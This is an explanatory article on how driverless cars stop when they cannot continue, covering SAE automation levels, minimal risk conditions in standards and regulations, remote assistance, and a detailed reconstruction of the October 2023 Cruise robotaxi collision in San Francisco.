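# Overcautious stopping and minimal risk fallbacks in automated driving

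## How a driverless car drives and what it does when it cannot continue

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is engaged, without human supervision. A robotaxi is a passenger-service car that an ADS drives with no human driver on board. When a robotaxi cannot continue safely, or its software cannot confirm that it can, it usually slows, stops, or asks a remote worker for help. Engineers chose this behavior because a stationary car rarely hits anyone. However, a stopped car can still block a lane, and other drivers can run into it. These problems have become more visible as fleets have grown.

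### From sensors to steering

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering vocabulary that many regulators use, defines driving as steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning maneuvers, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The definition excludes choosing the destination. Engineers tend to group the work into four steps (perceive, predict, plan and act), which the computer repeats many times a second.

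A driverless car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the raw signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. Rain, low sun, parked trucks and unfamiliar objects all make that list less reliable. SAE International gives the example of an object in the lane that appears too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag. Lidar can measure the bag's size accurately but can't measure its weight.

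The software then predicts where everything that can move will be over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. Better sensors help less with this step, because no sensor measures intention. Even a perfect image of a pedestrian standing at the curb and looking at her phone is not enough to tell whether she will step into the road.

Planning software then compares candidate paths and speeds and discards those that break a traffic rule or bring the car too close to where another road user is likely to be. Engineers decide in advance how close is too close, or a model learns it from examples. Rules can also conflict, as when a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line. If every candidate that makes progress fails, the car can only stop. Some apparent timidity probably starts at this step, when the software has detected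 no particular danger but has found no way forward that passes its tests.

Finally, the computer sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The car follows them only roughly, because wet asphalt lengthens a stop and parts wear out. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left. The ADS detects the drift, corrects it, and continues in a restricted "limp-home" mode until the car reaches a stable stop.

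Errors in one step carry over into later steps. If the perception software labels a bag as a rock, the car will stop needlessly even when the planner works perfectly. Some newer systems train a single neural network across several of the steps, which makes the steps less distinct in the code but doesn't remove any of the uncertainties.

### Who responds when something goes wrong

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The levels are closer to a division of labor between the human and the system, though people often read them as grades of quality. The most useful question about each level is who has to respond when the technology fails or reaches its limits.

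| Level | Who drives while the feature is engaged | Who responds to a failure or a limit | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | Software steers and controls speed; a human driver watches the road and supervises | The driver, at once | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | The ADS | A person who stays ready to take over, after an alert or an evident failure | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | The ADS | The ADS | Limited conditions |
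| 5, full | The ADS | The ADS | Wherever a human driver could manage |

At Level 2 the human is still the driver, even when they are not paying attention to the road. At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay able to respond to an alert from the automated driving system (ADS), which keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. Some Level 3 features can pull onto a clear shoulder without help, but SAE International still classes them as Level 3 because they cannot do so every time it is needed. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. Its passengers may sleep, and if a sensor fails, the ADS must bring the car to a stop. Robotaxis that run without a driver are Level 4.

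Each level applies to a feature, not a whole car, so one vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The levels describe roles, so "Level 4" doesn't indicate how well a car chooses when and where to stop.

In the table, "limited conditions" means the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which engineers designed an ADS to work. One feature might cover only freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits are less clear than these descriptions suggest. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the ADS relies on its map and the car ahead; if they stay faded, it alerts the human to take over. The ADS has to determine when the problem has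 lasted too long for it to keep driving, and an overcautious system will do so early.

Companies and regulators can also shrink the domain. Bad weather is a routine reason to do so. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area during storms in late November 2026. That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered construction zones, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but rules it finalized in April let it restrict a company by area, road type, weather or hours of operation.

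Fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS fails or leaves its operational design domain. For example, if a critical part fails on a robotaxi downtown, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and summons help. It has then reached a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. SAE International points out that a system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback, which is why Level 3 needs a person.

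### Help from a distance

The term "remote operator" covers two different jobs. One is remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the ADS information, a confirmation or a new goal while the ADS keeps driving. In the standard example, the car has stopped in front of an empty bag, and a person looking through its cameras recognizes the bag and sends an instruction to proceed. If the car meets unannounced roadwork, the person can supply a new path around it. In both cases the ADS still steers and watches for pedestrians.

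In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time. In SAE International's example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus parks itself at the roadside after a fault, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard over a wireless link. SAE International does not classify remote driving as automation, and it avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

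If the connection drops during remote assistance, the car can keep waiting where it is, but during remote driving a dropped connection leaves a moving vehicle without a driver. That is a good reason to prefer assistance, although relying on it means that some trips pause until a person answers.

### Two ways to be wrong

An ADS can err by acting on a danger that is not there (a false alarm, or false positive) or by failing to act on a real one (a miss, or false negative).

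For a system of given quality, needless stops and missed dangers trade off against each other. Suppose the software estimates the probability that an object is a real danger as *p*. Let *F* be the harm from a needless stop and *M* the harm from a missed danger, measured in the same unit. Braking has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, the car should brake even for an object that is 99.9 percent likely to be harmless.

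Real planners are more complex than this. They can slow down a little and wait half a second for a better look, which removes much of the trade-off, and better perception reduces both errors together. The simple version still shows where people can reasonably disagree. *F* is small on an empty residential street at noon, but much larger on a freeway with a truck close behind or across the doors of a fire station, because a needless stop there may itself hurt someone. If a designer treats *F* as small and constant, the car will stop too readily in the places where stopping does more harm.

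The same two errors arise when a car checks itself for faults. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could treat a harmless rounding discrepancy as a sign that the car had lost track of its position. The ADS shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The shutdown was a response to a false alarm, and it was more dangerous than continuing to drive would have been.

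### Three stops that look alike

News reports describe all sorts of halted robotaxis as "frozen" or "confused". At least three different things can be going on.

A car may brake sharply because its software responds to an object or danger that is absent or does not call for braking. Engineers call this unnecessary braking, or phantom braking. It may last only a second or two, and the driver behind is most at risk.

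A car with no fault may be stopped because it is waiting for confirmation. The ADS has encountered something it cannot resolve, such as the bag, and the car stays stopped until a remote assistant replies. The wait depends on the connection, how many assistants are on shift, and how many other cars have sent requests at the same time.

A car may also have stopped because a computing module, a sensor or the power supply failed. This is fallback in the strict sense. A remote assistant often cannot fix the problem with an instruction, and the car may stay where it is until somebody comes for it.

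A bystander cannot tell a car that is waiting from one that has broken down. If either sits in a travel lane for longer than traffic requires, the event is called a stall. A wait can also become more serious if the assistant cannot find a way forward and the company has to send a driver.

This distinction affects California's data, which companies now report by category. The DMV's April 2026 rules dropped "disengagement" reports, which recorded when the automated mode switched off during testing. Companies must instead report braking events, system failures and "immobilizations", the state's term for a stall that ends only when a person retrieves or drives the car. A robotaxi that blocks an intersection for six minutes, then moves off by itself after an instruction from a remote assistant, does not meet that definition. Companies must report braking events only for vehicles on a testing permit,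 not for those in full commercial service. The new data will therefore cover breakdowns well but include only some cases of hesitation.

### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

In the United States, the subject is largely about Waymo. The company operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as "up next", with London and Tokyo planned, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, relayed a spokesperson's figure of "over half a million trips each week" by November 17, 2026. That number had barely changed since March, but the fleet kept growing. Recall filings covered 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November.

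Waymo discloses little about how those cars are distributed. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in newer markets such as Denver. State data also point to a concentration in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or some 357,000 a week. That is probably more than half of its national total. Nearly half of its miles in the state carried no passenger. An empty car can block a lane just as a full one can, and it has nobody inside to call for help.

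Distance is the better measure of exposure to rare events. Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, and FutureSearch puts the figure at 6 million by late November. If the cars made one needless stop every 10,000 miles, a purely illustrative rate that most human drivers would find unremarkable in themselves, 6 million miles a week would mean 600 stops, many of them on the same few hundred downtown blocks. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

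Waymo's rivals include Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board, and Amazon's Zoox, which opened to the public in Las Vegas that September. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have built fleets in China. In California, 36 companies held permits in June 2026 to test with a human driver, and six had received permission to test without one. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was once Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco, lost its driverless permits after a collision in October 2023, and General Motors later closed the service.

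## The minimal risk condition in standards and regulations

Most rules about what a driverless car must do when it cannot continue are based on one definition, that of the minimal risk condition (MRC) in SAE International's engineering glossary. SAE defines an MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle after a fallback, "in order to reduce the risk of a crash", when the trip "cannot or should not be continued".

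"Stopped" excludes a car that is still moving slowly in limp-home mode, since that is only a way of reaching the stop. "Stable" presumably means that the car will stay where it is without anyone holding the brake. A "minimal" risk should be the lowest one available, but "reduce" only requires the stop to be less dangerous than the alternative, most naturally driving on.

A crash is the only harm the definition covers. A robotaxi that stopped across the doors of a fire station on an empty street at three in the morning would trap the fire engine inside, yet it would fully satisfy the definition because it is stable, stopped and unlikely to be hit.

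According to SAE International's notes, where the car stops at Levels 4 and 5 depends on the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. The ADS may stop the car in its current path, move it out of the active lanes, or drive it back to its depot.

This looseness matters more because legislators borrow from the document, even though SAE International presents it as a voluntary, descriptive vocabulary that sets no requirements. A 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature repeats its definition of fallback, including the reference to an MRC, almost word for word. A phrase that engineers wrote to sort features into levels can therefore become a safety requirement.

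### Condition, maneuver and safe state

The minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings the car to an MRC. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a car that simply brakes, without analyzing its surroundings, has not performed one, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless. Several of these researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions.

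A safe state is a stricter standard than a minimal risk condition (MRC). As Brettin and colleagues use the term, a system in a safe state poses no unreasonable risk. A car with failing sensors can be in an MRC but not a safe state if the least dangerous place it can reach, such as the right-hand lane of a freeway, is still unacceptably dangerous.

SAE International also separates the MRC from a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle's own systems brake it to a controlled stop in its path because the ADS can no longer control it. That might happen after both the main and the backup power fail. The term also covers a Level 3 car that stops in its lane because the human ignored the request to take over. Two driverless cars can therefore be stopped in the same lane with their hazard lights on, with only one in an MRC because the other's ADS stopped working before braking began.

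### Stopping straight, in lane or on the shoulder

*Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), classifies the maneuvers by how much the car does before it stops. In a straight stop (type 1), the car mainly brakes. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay within its lane. In a road shoulder stop (type 3), it leaves the lane. Part 1 of the standard contains requirements and tests for straight and in-lane stops. ISO registered Part 2, on shoulder stops, as a new project in August 2024, and it was still a draft when researchers cited it in 2026. The finished requirements therefore cover only stops that normally leave the car in a travel lane.

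Under the standard, the car should make the safest stop it can, which is usually not the fastest one. It may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, and it can change from one type of maneuver to another. But once a maneuver has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A car that begins a maneuver because of a false alarm must therefore still stop and wait for a person.

The ISO standard covers how to stop well. ISO left out methods for detecting a failure and deciding to start the maneuver, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers. This is a large omission for overcautious stopping, since much of the trouble comes from cars that start to stop when they should not.

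It also excludes temporary stops by an ADS that is still able to drive and still within its operational design domain. The car that stops in front of an empty bag and requests remote assistance probably falls in this category. Its software has not ended the trip, so no minimal risk maneuver has begun and the car is not in an MRC, however long it stays stopped.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under the original version, if the driver ignores the request to take over, the car slows to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. This is reasonable in traffic jams, where these systems were first used.

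EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. As Brettin and colleagues quote it, the maneuver is aimed at "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". They reject the regulation's equation of this safe condition with an MRC. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, report that European rules require the maneuver when the ADS cannot do its task, reaches the limits of its operational design domain, or is "stuck". The "stuck" condition is potentially broader than ISO's trigger, since a car waiting for help in front of a bag is arguably stuck.

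Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car in a minimal risk condition to provide the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic situation, which is a wider aim than avoiding crashes. The act also requires the car to enter this condition when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. A German robotaxi blocked by a delivery van, with a solid line to its left, would therefore have to stop, and a human supervisor could then approve a way around.

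The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the newest international rules on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the text as UN Regulation 185 and notes that its drafters changed the fallback requirements shortly before adoption. Countries can still opt out, because the regulation will bind only the parties to the underlying agreement that have not objected or declined to apply it, according to a July notice from the United Nations (2026).

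China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on July 1, 2027. The ministry's summary, as reported in China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), covers testing, preventing misuse, and checking that Level 3 drivers are ready to take over, but not where a car should stop. The United States relies more on companies' own assessments. Kröger and Brettin contrast its voluntary safety reports with Europe's system, in which an authority approves each vehicle type before sale.

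Standards and regulations may drop the word "minimal". The April 2021 edition of the SAE vocabulary is still the latest, but SAE International and ISO began revising their joint version in August 2023. In December 2025, Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition", which he thought unfortunate. A May 2026 UN draft listed by GlobalAutoRegs already replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" describes a stop in a live lane more accurately, but it no longer suggests that the car must find the best stop available.

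### Smith's argument for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, has campaigned for years for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as an MRC. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he starts from SAE International's note that the stop varies with the failure and with the design of the ADS. If so, the MRC is whatever stop a given ADS can manage at the time, so an ADS that can only stop in its own lane reaches its MRC by doing that. Because a Level 4 ADS is one that can always reach an MRC without human help, any system that reliably stops, no matter where, would be Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. Smith regards this as absurd because the classic Level 3 feature stops the car when the human fails to respond but does not consistently get it to the shoulder.

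Other passages of the SAE document support him. One is the passage on Level 3 features that can reach an MRC only where the shoulder is clear. In another, a passenger pulls an emergency lever, and the ADS then either reaches an MRC, for example on an adjacent shoulder, or stops in its path. In both passages a stop in the lane appears to fall short of an MRC, although the notes to the definition allow it to count as one.

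Smith proposes splitting the term MRC in two. The "attainable" MRC is the best state the car can reach given all its faults, including those in its ADS. The "expected" MRC is the state it should reach given the condition of the road and the rest of the vehicle, without allowing for ADS failures. The minimum requirement applies to the expected MRC, so the car should stop outside an active travel lane unless the road or the non-ADS parts of the vehicle prevent it.

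He works through three cases. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the ADS may be unable to tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. The ADS has still failed, even if it behaved sensibly after the collision, because a drivable vehicle on an open road should have reached the shoulder.

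He had also proposed a ladder of stopping places that runs from stopping in place, through an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot, to the front of a hospital emergency department. The last rung shows that the best place to stop can depend on who is inside the car.

Smith applied the argument to Waymo after its cars blocked San Francisco intersections during a power outage. He considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC while it waits for remote assistance. If it "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. The label matters because a robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) told US senators that a federal advisory committee had warned a year before the outage about "unexpected stops in hazardous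 locations" when cars and their remote staff cannot communicate quickly.

The right stop depends on the fault. SAE International notes that the ADS may have to compare the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. A car that cannot see to its right, for example, should not cross a lane to satisfy a rule. This is a good reason not to require every car to reach the shoulder, and Smith does not propose that. On his account, the car should still stop where it is, but the company has to count the event as a failure of its ADS and can't describe it as the system working as designed. Without a minimum requirement, a cheap system with no backup sensors meets its own standard more easily than a good one.

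A more awkward problem, which Smith concedes, is deciding where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. He asks whether a brake actuator is part of the ADS, and whether the answer changes if a conventional car would have the same part. Companies and regulators could argue about this after every serious stall of a purpose-built robotaxi, because its systems are closely integrated.

### Four places to stop

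The definition works fairly well for a rail crossing. A car stopped on the tracks is stable, but a train may hit it, so the stop does not reduce the risk of a crash. An ADS that is still working should clear the tracks first. The definition does not help if the ADS has lost power, because the vehicle will then stop wherever it is.

The definition and the notes support different conclusions about stopping in a freeway lane. Kröger and Brettin observe that a stop in a motorway lane is not usually considered safe, because the traffic behind is so much faster. In SAE International's own example, a Level 4 freeway feature moves the vehicle out of the active lanes before stopping. Yet a stop in the travel path can still count as an MRC under the notes. Smith's floor is best suited to this case.

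Neither the definition nor the floor rules out stopping at a fire-station exit. A car that has pulled off the street onto the station's driveway is outside any travel lane, is unlikely to be hit, and ranks fairly high on Smith's ladder. But it is in one of the worst places in the neighborhood to stop, because it can block fire engines. A rule that covers this case has to explicitly mention obstruction, or at least emergency access.

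Stopping in the lane of a tunnel without a shoulder passes Smith's test too easily, since the road itself prevents anything better. But the tunnel may end 400 meters ahead, and a car with a minor fault might do better to drive out slowly than to stop where the view is short, the radio signal may be poor, and passengers have nowhere to walk. The definition permits driving out but doesn't require the ADS to look that far ahead.

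### Stopping now or driving 300 meters

The total crash risk of an option is roughly the risk of the maneuver plus the risk per minute of standing where the car stops, multiplied by the minutes until someone clears it. **Every number in this example is invented**, and each is in expected crashes per million such events.

Suppose a robotaxi on a freeway loses one sensor. Stopping immediately in its lane carries a risk of 20 for the maneuver, plus 100 for each minute the car stands there. Driving 300 meters to a shoulder at 30 kilometers per hour takes 36 seconds and carries a risk of 500, because the car has to change lanes with impaired sensing, but standing on the shoulder adds only 5 per minute. A tow crew needs 25 minutes in either case.

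| Situation (invented numbers) | Stop at once in the lane | Drive 300 meters, then stop out of the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, one sensor lost | 20 + 100 × 25 = 2,520 | 500 + 5 × 25 = 625 |
| Freeway, ADS almost blind | 20 + 100 × 25 = 2,520 | 4,000 + 5 × 25 = 4,125 |
| City street, one sensor lost | 5 + 4 × 25 = 105 | 100 + 1 × 25 = 125 |

With one sensor lost, driving on is about four times safer than stopping. With an almost blind ADS, stopping is safer, as expected from the reply to Smith. The clearance time matters just as much. In the first row, the two options are equally safe if the lane is cleared in about five minutes, so a company that could clear it in four minutes could defend stopping, but one that needed 40 could not. Response time therefore affects the safety of the maneuver, though companies tend to treat it as a customer service issue.

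On the city street, staying in the lane carries slightly less crash risk than moving to the curb, because slow traffic makes the stop less dangerous and the move itself adds risk. If each minute of blocked traffic does as much harm as another 2 units of crash risk, the total for staying rises to 155 and the car should move. An ADS built strictly around the SAE definition would still stay in the lane.

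The calculation also treats all crashes alike, although a freeway collision is more likely to be fatal. It assumes a constant risk per minute, but the risk is probably highest in the first minute, before a queue forms or anyone puts out a warning sign.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Regulators have written much more about entering an MRC than about leaving one. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a fully automated vehicle may leave an MRC only after the ADS's self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO requires human interaction before the car resumes. In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the maneuver the stationary car proposes, then accepts it or chooses another. According to Kröger and Brettin, Swiss rules are stricter and allow only a driver on the spot to move a car that cannot move off by itself.

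These rules work for a car that stopped for heavy rain, once the rain has passed, but they work poorly when the fault persists. If a failed sensor stops a car in a freeway lane, the cause of the stop remains, yet the car may be able to creep to the shoulder, which would be safer for everyone. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance for a car whose fault remains and which someone has to remove from the road.

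They see three options for the person in charge: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it drive slowly to a better place. Each can go wrong. The connection may drop during the move, leaving the car in a worse place. A damaged car may swerve into the next lane. Drivers who have been steering around a stationary car may not expect it to move. Even when the car is on a hard shoulder, where it is safest, rejoining fast traffic may be more dangerous than waiting.

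Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver and, with small groups of experts, traced five of them through branching yes-or-no questions. In most of these cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. But a shoulder stop could become unsafe later as traffic changed, so they advise ending it as soon as possible. The evidence is modest, since it comes from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and concerns privately owned cars rather than robotaxis. Still, it shows that the rules leave much to a remote worker who may be responsible for several vehicles and who sees the scene mainly through the sensors of the car that has just failed.

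Remote help can also take a car to a place where it can't stop safely by itself. Brettin and colleagues describe an ADS that reaches a construction site it was not designed for and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails midway, the operator can't control the car, and the ADS is outside the conditions in which its fallback works. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform an adequate minimal risk maneuver without a connection.

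### Roadside refuges

All of these options are easier if there is somewhere to stop. Some motorways in England that lack a permanent hard shoulder have marked emergency bays for breakdowns, and driverless cars could use similar bays. If bays are 600 meters apart, a car that fails at a random point is on average 300 meters from the next one, as in the example above. If they are 1,200 meters apart, the average drive at 30 kilometers per hour takes 72 seconds and the longest takes 144. Backup power, sensors and brakes have to last that long, so manufacturers need to build in more redundancy if a road authority builds fewer bays.

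A useful bay also needs mobile coverage, a place on the car's map, and enough length for the car to gain speed before it rejoins traffic. Capacity is harder to plan because a shared software fault or a network outage can stop many cars at once, and Kröger and Brettin warn that a road shoulder may not have acceptable space for several vehicles from one fleet. Under ISO's definition, the shoulder is for vehicles with problems but also lets emergency vehicles get past congestion. A row of robotaxis stopped there would block emergency vehicles even if each car had reached a valid MRC.

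Where nobody can build refuges, Kröger and Brettin suggest shrinking the operational design domain to exclude roads where a car's fallback would leave it in an unacceptable place, even if the car can drive there well. Excluding a freeway bridge may be a small loss, but a robotaxi service could lose many narrow downtown streets, where its passengers want to go.

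## Pulling over or staying put: the Cruise collision of October 2023

Choosing between stopping at once and driving on to a better place is harder after a crash, because the ADS may be wrong about what is in front of or under the car. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull out of traffic. The public record of that maneuver is unusually detailed because it includes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

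Cruise paid for both. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm also represented General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The times and speeds come mostly from the car's data and are probably accurate. The judgments about what anyone could reasonably have expected need more caution, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disputes several of them from a safety engineer's standpoint.

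### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, about to cross Market Street. It was in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan on its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds while both cars accelerated toward her, then paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

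| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is traveling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi 21.5 feet short of the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
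| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the ADS into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet farther on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the second impact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so the ADS would have had to react with no delay. A human driver needs at least 1.1 seconds to react and would probably have hit her too.

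Koopman responds that the software had earlier warnings. It had tracked the pedestrian stopping in a traffic lane, and a camera recorded the Nissan striking her almost three seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent found that the ADS checked whether the pedestrian or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path but did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent nonetheless states in its summary that reacting to the Nissan's impact might not have prevented the second one. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, under which the robotaxi would have had about two seconds to spare.

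### How a frontal impact became a side impact

In Cruise's cars, a collision detection subsystem determined the response after contact. It estimated the collision's severity from the kind of object, the side of the car it had struck, and other variables that the public version of the annex omits. The car made an emergency stop and stayed in place if the estimated severity was higher, and made an "outermost lane stop" if it was lower. Cruise had designed this pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

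The subsystem located the impact from the positions of objects that the ADS had been tracking just beforehand. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, was in view. The tracking data therefore put her beside the car, and the subsystem registered a side impact, whose lower severity triggered the pullover.

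The ADS's important error was misjudging where the pedestrian was. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact, and after that it detected little more than occupied space. But the subsystem treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible vulnerable road user, so a confident label of "pedestrian" would have led to the same maneuver.

A map error also contributed. The robotaxi first stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for the pullover. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the ADS drove on to find a pullover location. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis.

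The car continued its pullover despite evidence from its own systems that something was badly wrong. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the moment of contact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes had triggered as the front wheel went over her, and traction control activated two seconds into the pullover because her body was resisting the car's motion.

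A second misdiagnosis ended the dragging. The left rear wheel was turning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and a diagnostic function registered this as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was...* (2024). The ADS responded to the supposed fault by stopping. Otherwise it could have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. As Koopman notes, the car took another three seconds to come to rest, although Exponent calls the stop "immediate".

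Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to any of this. Koopman therefore treats the case as a functional insufficiency, the safety standard ISO 21448's term for a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. Self-checks for broken parts could not have prevented the pullover, though one of them cut it short by luck.

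### What the recall changed

A month later, Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes the defect narrowly, as the risk that a car would pull over when it should stay where it was after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2.

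The filing does not explain how. Engineers might have improved the way the subsystem locates an impact, or they might have made the car stay put by default after any contact with a possible person. With the first change, the choice of maneuver would still depend on a measurement taken during a collision, when accurate measurement is difficult.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The day after the collision, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called it an "edge case" and declined to ground the fleet. Cruise's cars had by then driven a little over 5 million miles. On the company's estimate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5 and 40 percent, so the event was unlucky but not extraordinary. At the same rate, a larger fleet driving 6 million miles a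 week, as Waymo's was in late 2026 with different software, would have one such collision every two to 17 weeks.

### Should a car stay put after contact?

Cruise designed its post-collision maneuver to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". That is sensible after an ordinary scrape between two cars, but pulling over is safe only if the ADS has a correct picture of the scene, and a collision makes that picture less reliable. People and objects end up too close for the sensors to detect properly, the software loses track of them, and they lie in positions that it has rarely had to interpret. A car with a failed sensor can allow for the failure, but on October 2 every sensor worked, and the ADS had no indication that its diagnosis was wrong.

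Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath the car, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before pulling over. Its remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps.

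If the car had paused for a few seconds, a remote worker would therefore have been connected before it moved. It is less certain that the worker would have kept it still, since Cruise's remote staff initially described the event as a minor collision. The emergency crews who arrived eight minutes later asked the remote center to leave the car in place until they could free the pedestrian, even though a tire was resting on at least one of her legs.

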